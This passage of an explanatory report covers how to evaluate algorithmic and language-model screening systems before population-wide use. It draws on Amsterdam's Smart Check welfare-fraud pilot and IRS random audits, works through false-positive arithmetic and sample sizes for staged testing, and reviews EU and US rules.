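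The city followed most of the standard advice on fairness. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, whose objections were the reason it dropped age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project, arguing that running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

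#### Which measure of fairness

The city wanted the same share of each group to be wrongly flagged. An application is wrongly flagged if it is flagged but didn't deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical audit of the model, shows how much the assessment of bias depends on that choice of measure. The table gives the audit's figures for the original model.

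| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appeared unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the last. The figures also imply that about half of the applicants in these data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%.

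#### From the dry run to the pilot

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to a parallel run. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions for comparison, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

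The city then changed how much each past application counted in training. It gave less weight to applications that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on real applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications over the whole pilot. The bias was now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports' analysis also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city carried out more investigations than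 before, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem.

The change in base rate probably explains the extra investigations. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If that score meant a 56% chance that a case deserved investigation in training data where half the cases did, it would mean only about a 9% chance among ordinary applicants, assuming 7% of them deserved it. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have easily fixed this, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

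Some of the bias may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot wrongly flagged 45 of 800 men and 55 of 800 women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but with so few cases, women's true risk of being wrongly flagged could be anywhere from about 18% lower than men's to 80% higher.

The city's account is more favourable. Its summary on openresearch.amsterdam says the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Sources also differ on whether caseworkers independently reviewed the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced them, so the city had no direct comparison. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry on the model, describes staff checking applications after the model had flagged them, which is not an independent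 review. If the city could compare the model only with an earlier period, neither account of its performance is well supported.

#### Why the city stopped, and what people concluded

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that revealed "enormous bias". The city council agreed with his decision the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

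Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the project was a bad idea that no adjustment could fix. A model that treats migrants fairly overall may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and these biases are hard to detect. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the project meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always called the old process discriminatory too.

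Berkers has a point, because the city held the model to a standard that its caseworkers didn't meet, and no trial of 1,600 applications could prove that a system doesn't discriminate. But a new system also has to offer some benefit to justify its cost and risks. If Smart Check found problems no more often than caseworkers did, as Lighthouse Reports concludes, the city had good reason to drop it even without the bias. If false positives really fell, de Koning's extra year would have been worth considering.

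### Random tax audits

None of these trials reported randomly checking people who had not been flagged. The US tax authority, the IRS, does make such checks for research. From 2010 to 2014, it picked roughly 14,000 tax returns a year at random and examined them almost line by line.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 of these random audits to study how the IRS chooses people for ordinary audits. The researchers estimated that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to face an ordinary audit. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against voter records.

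Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Ordinary audits couldn't show why because of selective labels. The random audits revealed the errors in a representative group, so the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants (the actual audit rate) and see who would be audited.

| How the IRS chooses claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
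|---|---:|---:|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayments of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayments of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

In practice, the IRS's audits of these claimants closely resemble a search for overclaimed credits, which is also the stated aim of its main programme for auditing them. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, while the people hiding the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The racial disparity therefore came largely from the kind of error the IRS chose to look for, even though its software didn't use race.

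Targeting all underpaid tax would reverse the disparity and find about $10,200 per audit instead of $6,000. But an audit costs the IRS about $370 when the return has substantial business income and $23 when it doesn't. By these figures, the IRS would find about $30 for each dollar it spent on audits, compared with about $180 when it targets credits. On a fixed budget, it would have to audit far fewer people. According to CSSP, a policy advocacy group, the IRS commissioner at the time confirmed the study's findings and promised changes.

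Even a random audit that examines a tax return line by line can miss evasion, particularly among the richest taxpayers, and it burdens honest people. Random checks would be less useful to a bank than to a tax agency. About a quarter of Earned Income Tax Credit payments are improper, so random audits of claimants find plenty of errors. But at the running example's base rate, 72,000 randomly chosen account holders would include only about seven launderers. Random checks of closed alerts would find more launderers for the same effort, but the bank would learn nothing about customers whom no rule had ever flagged.

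## Designing an evaluation before use on a whole population

A few minutes of arithmetic could have shown Amsterdam, before its pilot began, that its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. A bank or agency that wants a language model to sort alerts, or to read everyone's records, can do the arithmetic first and then collect evidence in stages:

1. Write down what the system is looking for and what happens to a person it flags.
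2. Estimate the base rate, as a range.
3. Decide how many innocent people the system may flag.
4. Calculate the false-positive rate that this limit requires.
5. Test the system on past cases and planted ones.
6. Run it on live records without acting on its output.
7. Pilot it on a small part of the population.
8. Expand in stages, and stop if the results cross limits set before the pilot.

Setting the limit before seeing the test results matters because a team that already knows the results will be tempted to choose a limit that its system meets.

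### Deciding what a flag means

"Find money launderers" is too vague a target to test. The bank could be looking for people who knowingly launder money, for anyone whose account criminals are using, or for customers whom an experienced investigator would report. The choice can change which model looks best. When Kim and colleagues changed whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counted as a made-up reference, a different checker performed best. The bank can test a definition by giving the same 200 case files to two investigators separately. If they disagree about 40 of them, no model can agree with both investigators on those 40, and the bank should improve the definition before it compares models.

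The bank also has to specify what it will do when an account is flagged. It can accept flags being wrong far more often if they send a file to an analyst than if they freeze an account. If the bank tests flags only as a reason to review a file and later starts closing accounts based on them, it needs a new evaluation, even if the software hasn't changed.

### Setting a limit on false flags

Any estimate of the base rate will be very uncertain. Suppose a bank with 50 million customers thoroughly investigated 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and found one launderer. The 95% confidence interval for the number of launderers among all its customers would run from about 130 to about 28,000. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the expected results of a system that catches 90% of launderers and has a false-positive rate of 0.009%, the rate that gave a precision of 50% in the running example.

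| Launderers among 50 million people | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,500 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 22,500 | 4,500 | 83% |

The number of false flags stays the same because nearly everyone is innocent in all three cases. A limit on false flags is therefore a better target than a minimum precision, which the bank can't predict without knowing the base rate.

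The limit depends on how many cases the staff can investigate and how much harm a false flag does. If each investigation takes five hours, 9,000 flags would occupy about 26 full-time investigators, and the 27,000 flags in the last row would occupy 78. If one in 100 wrongly flagged customers loses her account, 4,500 false flags would cause 45 people to lose theirs. Statistics can't settle whether that is acceptable. Senior managers should decide and sign the decision, because the developers have an interest in a high limit.

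Suppose a model may wrongly flag at most 4,500 people a year in a population of 50 million. If it checks everyone's records once a year, its false-positive rate can be no higher than 0.009%. If it checks them every month and its errors are independent from month to month, the rate for each run can be no higher than about 0.00075%.

The target for a model that only sorts alerts is harder to meet than it looks, because the innocent people the rules flag are those whose records look most like a launderer's. In the running example, the rules have already flagged 499,950 innocent people, and the model can forward no more than 4,500 of them, or 0.9%. The model will also miss some of the launderers whom the rules caught.

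### Showing that the false-positive rate is low enough

If a system's true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* innocent people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a clean test the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is

*upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of innocent people tested*

For 1,000 people, this gives the bound of 0.3% mentioned earlier, at which precision could be as low as 3%. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.009% requires testing the system on about 33,000 innocent people with no false positives.

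Many good systems would fail that test by bad luck. A developer can make the test fairer by allowing a few false flags and using a larger sample. Each row of the table describes a test that a system with an actual false positive rate of 0.009% would pass only 5% of the time. The last column shows how often a system with one-third that rate would pass.

| False flags allowed | Innocent people needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.003% passes |
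|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33,300 | 37% |
| 3 | 86,200 | 74% |
| 5 | 116,800 | 86% |
| 10 | 188,500 | 97% |

The bank has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with the first row, sees two false flags and then enlarges the sample, the 5% no longer holds.

For a model that only sorts alerts, the samples can be about 100 times smaller, because its target false positive rate is 100 times higher. A test on 333 innocent alerts would be enough if the model flagged none of them, so a single bank could run it in a few weeks.

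Checking a random sample of 33,300 customers takes less work than its size suggests. Only about three would be launderers, so investigators need to examine only the people the system flags. But the cases have to be independent. Running 1,000 files through the model 33 times isn't the same as testing 33,000 people, and neither is generating 33,000 variations on a few invented customers. The sample should also cover a whole year, since bonuses and holiday spending change what normal payments look like.

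The bank needs this measurement even if its threshold sounds strict. Huang and colleagues simulated two detectors whose rules seemed about equally demanding, and found false-positive rates of 36% and 0.27%. At a base rate of 2%, the detectors' precision was 5% and 88%, respectively. They also argue that a test made up almost entirely of real cases is "close to no evidence" about performance where real cases are rare, because it hardly measures the false-positive rate.

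### Estimating how many launderers the system misses

Sensitivity is much harder to measure. A system that catches 90% of launderers at a false-positive rate of 0.009% flags 9,000 people and misses 500 launderers among the 49.99 million people it doesn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged people would contain, on average, 0.1 launderers. If investigators found none, there could still be almost 15,000 missed launderers under the 3/*n* rule, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

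Investigators can learn more from the same 10,000 investigations if they concentrate on people with higher scores. They then have to weight the results, because the people they investigate represent different numbers of customers. In this example, they divide the unflagged people into three bands.

| Score | People in the band | People investigated | Launderers found | People each one stands for | Estimated launderers missed |
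|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Middle | 1 million | 4,000 | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Lowest | 48.94 million | 4,000 | 0 | 12,235 | 0 |

The estimate is 500 missed launderers. With the 4,500 caught, that gives a sensitivity of 90%. Without weights, scaling up the 11 launderers found in 10,000 investigations would give an estimate of about 55,000 missed, more than 100 times too high.

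The estimate is weakest in the lowest band. If investigators had found one launderer there, the estimated number of launderers would have risen by 12,235 and the estimated sensitivity would have fallen to 26%. Sampling by the model's own score finds launderers who scored just below the threshold, but reveals little about those who scored very low. The bank can partly correct for this by using a different system, such as the old rules or a map of who pays whom, to choose some of the people to investigate.

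Planted cases test whether the system catches particular methods of laundering. The bank creates fictional accounts, or copies confirmed old cases with the names changed, and runs them through the system alongside real accounts. If it plants 29 cases and the system catches them all, the bank can be 95% confident that the system catches more than 90% of similar cases. Each method needs its own set, and someone must remove the planted cases before staff report a fictional customer to the authorities. The bank should also plant difficult innocent customers, such as our nurse, the restaurant owner and a family that sends money abroad every month.

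The bank can also use launderers who are later discovered in some other way, such as through branch staff or a police request. It runs the system on their records as they stood before anyone suspected them. If the system flags 120 of 200 such people, its sensitivity for this group is probably between 53% and 67%. As another source, the Wolfsberg Group proposes that banks try entirely new experimental models on activity below the current alert threshold.

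None of these methods gives the true sensitivity for all launderers. They are most useful when their estimates differ. For example, a system that catches 95% of planted cases but only 60% of the cases that branch staff report is probably missing laundering techniques that nobody thought to plant.

### Testing groups separately

The overall false-positive rate can be low even when the rate in one group is high. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% in each of ten groups requires at least 33,000 innocent people from each group. Small groups therefore need a larger share of the sample than of the population, and the bank has to weight each group by its share of customers to get the overall rate. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of customers but half the sample, and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of the minority and 0.01% of everyone else. The unweighted rate in the sample is 0.055%, almost five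 times the true overall rate of 0.012%.

Comparing two groups takes even more people. If the system flags 0.009% of innocent people in one group and twice that share in another, the bank needs about 260,000 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a model that sorts alerts, with rates of 0.9% and 1.8%, the bank needs about 2,600 innocent alerts from each group, which is more than the number of cases in Amsterdam's whole pilot.

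The bank should name the groups it will compare in advance. If it compares 20 pairs of groups that the system treats identically, it should expect about one "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% level. It should also report results for each type of customer separately. In the stock-market test by Huang and colleagues, 59% of all detections were false, but that overall figure was not representative of any of the three lists of dates.

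### Testing the whole chain

The outcome for a customer depends on the model, the prompt, the documents the model retrieves, the threshold, the reviewers and any appeal, so the bank has to test these together. Suppose the rules flag 1% of innocent people, the model passes on 0.9% of those cases, and staff pass on 20% of what the model passes on. Out of 50 million innocent people, 900 are still flagged after all three steps. If staff usually defer to the model and pass on 70%, the number is about 3,150.

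A test also needs a rule for cases in which the system gives no answer. Kim and colleagues' rule-based reference checker reached no verdict on 14% of references. It caught 99% of the made-up references if those cases are excluded, but 82% if they count as cleared. In another of their runs, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 651 of 831 questions because of errors in the outside service. At that failure rate, a bank whose software closes an alert when a request fails could dismiss about a fifth of its alerts.

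Reviewers should work on the test cases without knowing how each one was chosen, and should have as much time per case as on a normal day. If the bank mixes the new model's flags with flags from the old rules and some randomly chosen customers, it can see whether reviewers confirm the model's flags because of the evidence or because the model raised them.

The bank needs to test its appeals process separately. It can give the staff who handle complaints planted cases of innocent customers with good documents, such as the solicitor's letter about the nurse's inheritance, and measure how many they clear and how long it takes. Customers can appeal only against actions they can see, such as a frozen account. The bank isn't allowed to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report, so it has to catch mistaken reports before it files them.

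### From the parallel run to full use

A parallel run on everyone quickly puts an upper limit on the number of false flags. If the system flags 9,000 of 50 million people, its false-positive rate can't be above 0.018%, even if every flag is wrong. Investigators can then check a random 400 of the 9,000. If 200 are correct, precision is between about 45% and 55%.

The bank has reason to run the earlier tests first, because a smaller test can rule out most bad systems before a machine reads 50 million people's records, which is itself an intrusion. A parallel run also can't be entirely free of consequences, because the bank has a legal duty to report anyone investigators come to suspect while checking the flags. "No action" can therefore only mean that nothing happens because of the flag alone.

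The pilot is the first test of how staff behave when they rely on the system. Suppose it covers 500,000 randomly chosen customers, and the bank expects 90 flags, 45 of them correct. The bank could decide beforehand to stop if fewer than 36 flags are correct. A system with a true precision of 50% would fall below this threshold only about 2% of the time, while one with a precision of 25% would almost always fall below it.

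A pilot of 500,000 people can miss rare harms. If none of the 45 people it wrongly flags loses an account, the true rate of account loss among wrongly flagged people could still be as high as about 6%, or nearly 300 of the 4,500 wrongly flagged in full use. If the next stage covers five million customers and none of the roughly 450 wrongly flagged people loses an account, that upper bound falls to about 30 people in full use. This is a good reason to include a stage of five million before expanding to 50 million.

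The bank should judge each stage when it ends, but stop the system at once if it causes serious harm. A team that checks results weekly and expands the system after the first good result will eventually expand a bad one. Someone outside the project should have the power to stop it, because the people who have spent two years building the system will find reasons to continue.

### When a change requires a new test

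A result applies only to the version of the model the bank tested. Kim and colleagues treat every result from a model on an outside company's servers as a dated snapshot, because the model can change. A bank that uses such a model should insist on a fixed version and advance notice of any change.

Some retesting is needed after any change that could alter who is flagged, such as a new model version, a reworded prompt, an updated policy document for the model to retrieve, or a new source of data. Repeating the whole protocol each time would be impractical, because policy documents may change every month. The bank can instead run the old and new versions on the same cases and check only those where the results differ, since the others can't affect the difference between the two error rates. If the results differ for 2% of 500,000 alerts, investigators can check a random 400 of those 10,000.

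A new group of customers or a more serious action changes the assumptions behind the limit, so the bank has to go back to the first step.

Between tests, the number of flags is a sensitive warning sign. If the system normally raises 9,000 flags, chance alone should rarely move the total by more than about 200, while doubling the false-positive rate would add 4,500. The total could also fall, either because the system raises fewer false flags or because it misses more launderers. Planting a few known cases every week would help the bank tell which.

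### Secret data and independent evaluators

Developers shouldn't be the only people who evaluate their own system, but banks can't hand customer records to outsiders, and intelligence agencies are more secretive still. The US National Research Council's 2008 report on counterterrorism programmes, discussed earlier, set out a framework for this problem with two sets of questions. The first set covers effectiveness, including whether the programme has a clear purpose, a sound scientific basis, experimental evidence and reliable data, and whether it would work at full scale. The second covers law and values, including how much personal data the programme needs, who oversees it and how people it harms can get redress.

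The committee wanted agencies to answer these questions before deploying any programme, classified or not, and at intervals afterwards. It recommended that developers work with synthetic data about an invented population, then test the system at a modest number of sites before using it more widely.

This sequence protects privacy well, but tests on synthetic data can't measure how often a system flags real innocent people. Most of that evidence must therefore come from the field test, which needs the sample sizes above. The framework is a list of questions and doesn't specify sample sizes or limits on error rates, so an agency could answer every question and still deploy a system that flags 100 innocent people for every terrorist.

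A secret programme can still be tested independently. Evaluators with security clearances can work inside the agency and report to someone outside the programme. They can keep their own test cases, so that developers can't tune the system to them. The agency can also give them a dated, sealed list of the people it has flagged before anyone investigates, so that it can't choose its successes afterwards. But evaluators can't create more real cases. With seven known couriers, SKYNET's sensitivity would have been just as uncertain whoever had tested it.

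An agency that buys a language model may not have access to its inner workings or training data. In that case, US federal rules, described below, allow the agency to either query the model and observe its answers or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. Querying the model is safer, because a vendor that has the test cases could train on them.

### What the rules require

#### The European Union

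The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of evaluation. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must test them against measures and thresholds defined beforehand, tell users how accurate the systems are, and design them for human oversight. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

Most bank triage falls outside these duties. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud from that entry, and money-laundering monitoring isn't on the list. According to the preamble, the law-enforcement category shouldn't include financial intelligence units when they carry out administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law. Police software that profiles people to detect or investigate crimes is on the list. The same model applied to the same payments could therefore be high-risk when the police use it but not when a bank or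 financial intelligence unit does. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

The high-risk duties for these listed uses also don't begin until 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. A separate ban already applies to using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime, but it doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

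The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks make automated decisions, including with AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" before a bank refuses or ends a relationship with a customer or changes how closely it checks her. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious activity report, so our nurse could not challenge the decision she would most want to.

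The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more generally. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects that is based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, having a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the model may not satisfy the law. The GDPR also requires organisations to assess the risks before they begin extensive profiling of this kind. But neither regulation sets a maximum false-positive rate or specifies how large a test should be.

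#### US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB, sets the main rules for US agencies. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and compare its benefits with those of the existing process. A reviewer inside the agency who didn't help develop the system must examine the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, reassess it after significant modifications, and give people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. It must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

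These duties match much of the protocol, but they have large gaps. An agency could argue that a model that only ranks leads isn't a principal basis for any decision, and OMB accepts that AI can be part of such a process without being high-impact. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although a pilot may be the first time a flag affects a real person. The officer can also waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations, though the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

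The biggest gap is national security, where agencies search the largest populations for the rarest targets. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the testing requirements, though OMB encourages them to, and none of the memorandum applies to AI that is part of a national security system.

#### US banks

US banks have less specific rules for language models than for older software. *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the current guidance on testing and monitoring models, issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal regulators. It replaced guidance from 2011 and withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work. It recommends practices for development, validation and monitoring, but it isn't enforceable. It excludes simple fixed rules, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.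 If a bank could sort the same alerts with fixed rules, a conventional classifier or a language model, the guidance would cover only the classifier.

Despite the exclusion, language models remain subject to the general expectations for how banks manage risk, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the US government's new term for AI. The OCC suggests that controls should depend on what happens if a system fails, not on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. For alert triage, this supports stricter tests for a model that closes alerts than for one that summarizes them.

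According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after material changes, and may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. These steps are optional, because the framework sets no requirements for banks. An examiner could ask a bank for its false-positive rate among innocent customers, but neither document requires the bank to have measured it.

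### The cost of waiting

Banks object that strict testing keeps useful systems out of service while criminals keep operating. The Wolfsberg Group asks regulators to reject parallel running, in which a bank runs its old and new monitoring systems side by side, and calls for less paperwork on model risk. It argues that new technology already takes years to produce benefits, and that a bank should accept missing some cases the old system caught if the new one finds more valuable ones.

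Delay can do a lot of harm. Suppose the old rules catch half of the 5,000 launderers each year and the new system would catch 90%. Every six months of testing would then let about 1,000 more launderers go unnoticed. It would also prolong the harm from the old rules, which may never have passed a test like this. If the old rules wrongly flag 500,000 people and early results show that the new system would flag far fewer, the bank has little reason to keep the old rules until it has proved a false positive rate of 0.009%.

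Most of the protocol need not cause much delay. A test on past cases takes days or weeks. During a parallel run, the old system keeps working and the bank can report any launderers that investigators confirm among the new system's flags, so it gets some of the benefit early. The group's complaint is fair if a bank has to investigate every alert from both systems for a year. Checking a few hundred of the cases on which the systems disagree would answer most of the same questions at a small fraction of the cost.

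Testing before launch also matters more for errors that nobody will notice once the system is in use. If a new system floods investigators with false flags, they will notice on the first day and can switch it off. But if it wrongly closes the alerts on a certain kind of launderer, or its persuasive explanations lead staff to report innocent customers, those errors could continue for years.

The amount of evidence required before a system is used should depend on what the system will do. A model that changes the order in which staff read existing alerts can start after a fairly short test, because staff can still reach the cases it ranks low. A model that closes alerts also needs regular random checks of the closed ones. A model that scans the records of people whom nobody suspects creates a new risk for all of them, so the case for completing every step of the evaluation before full use is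 much stronger.
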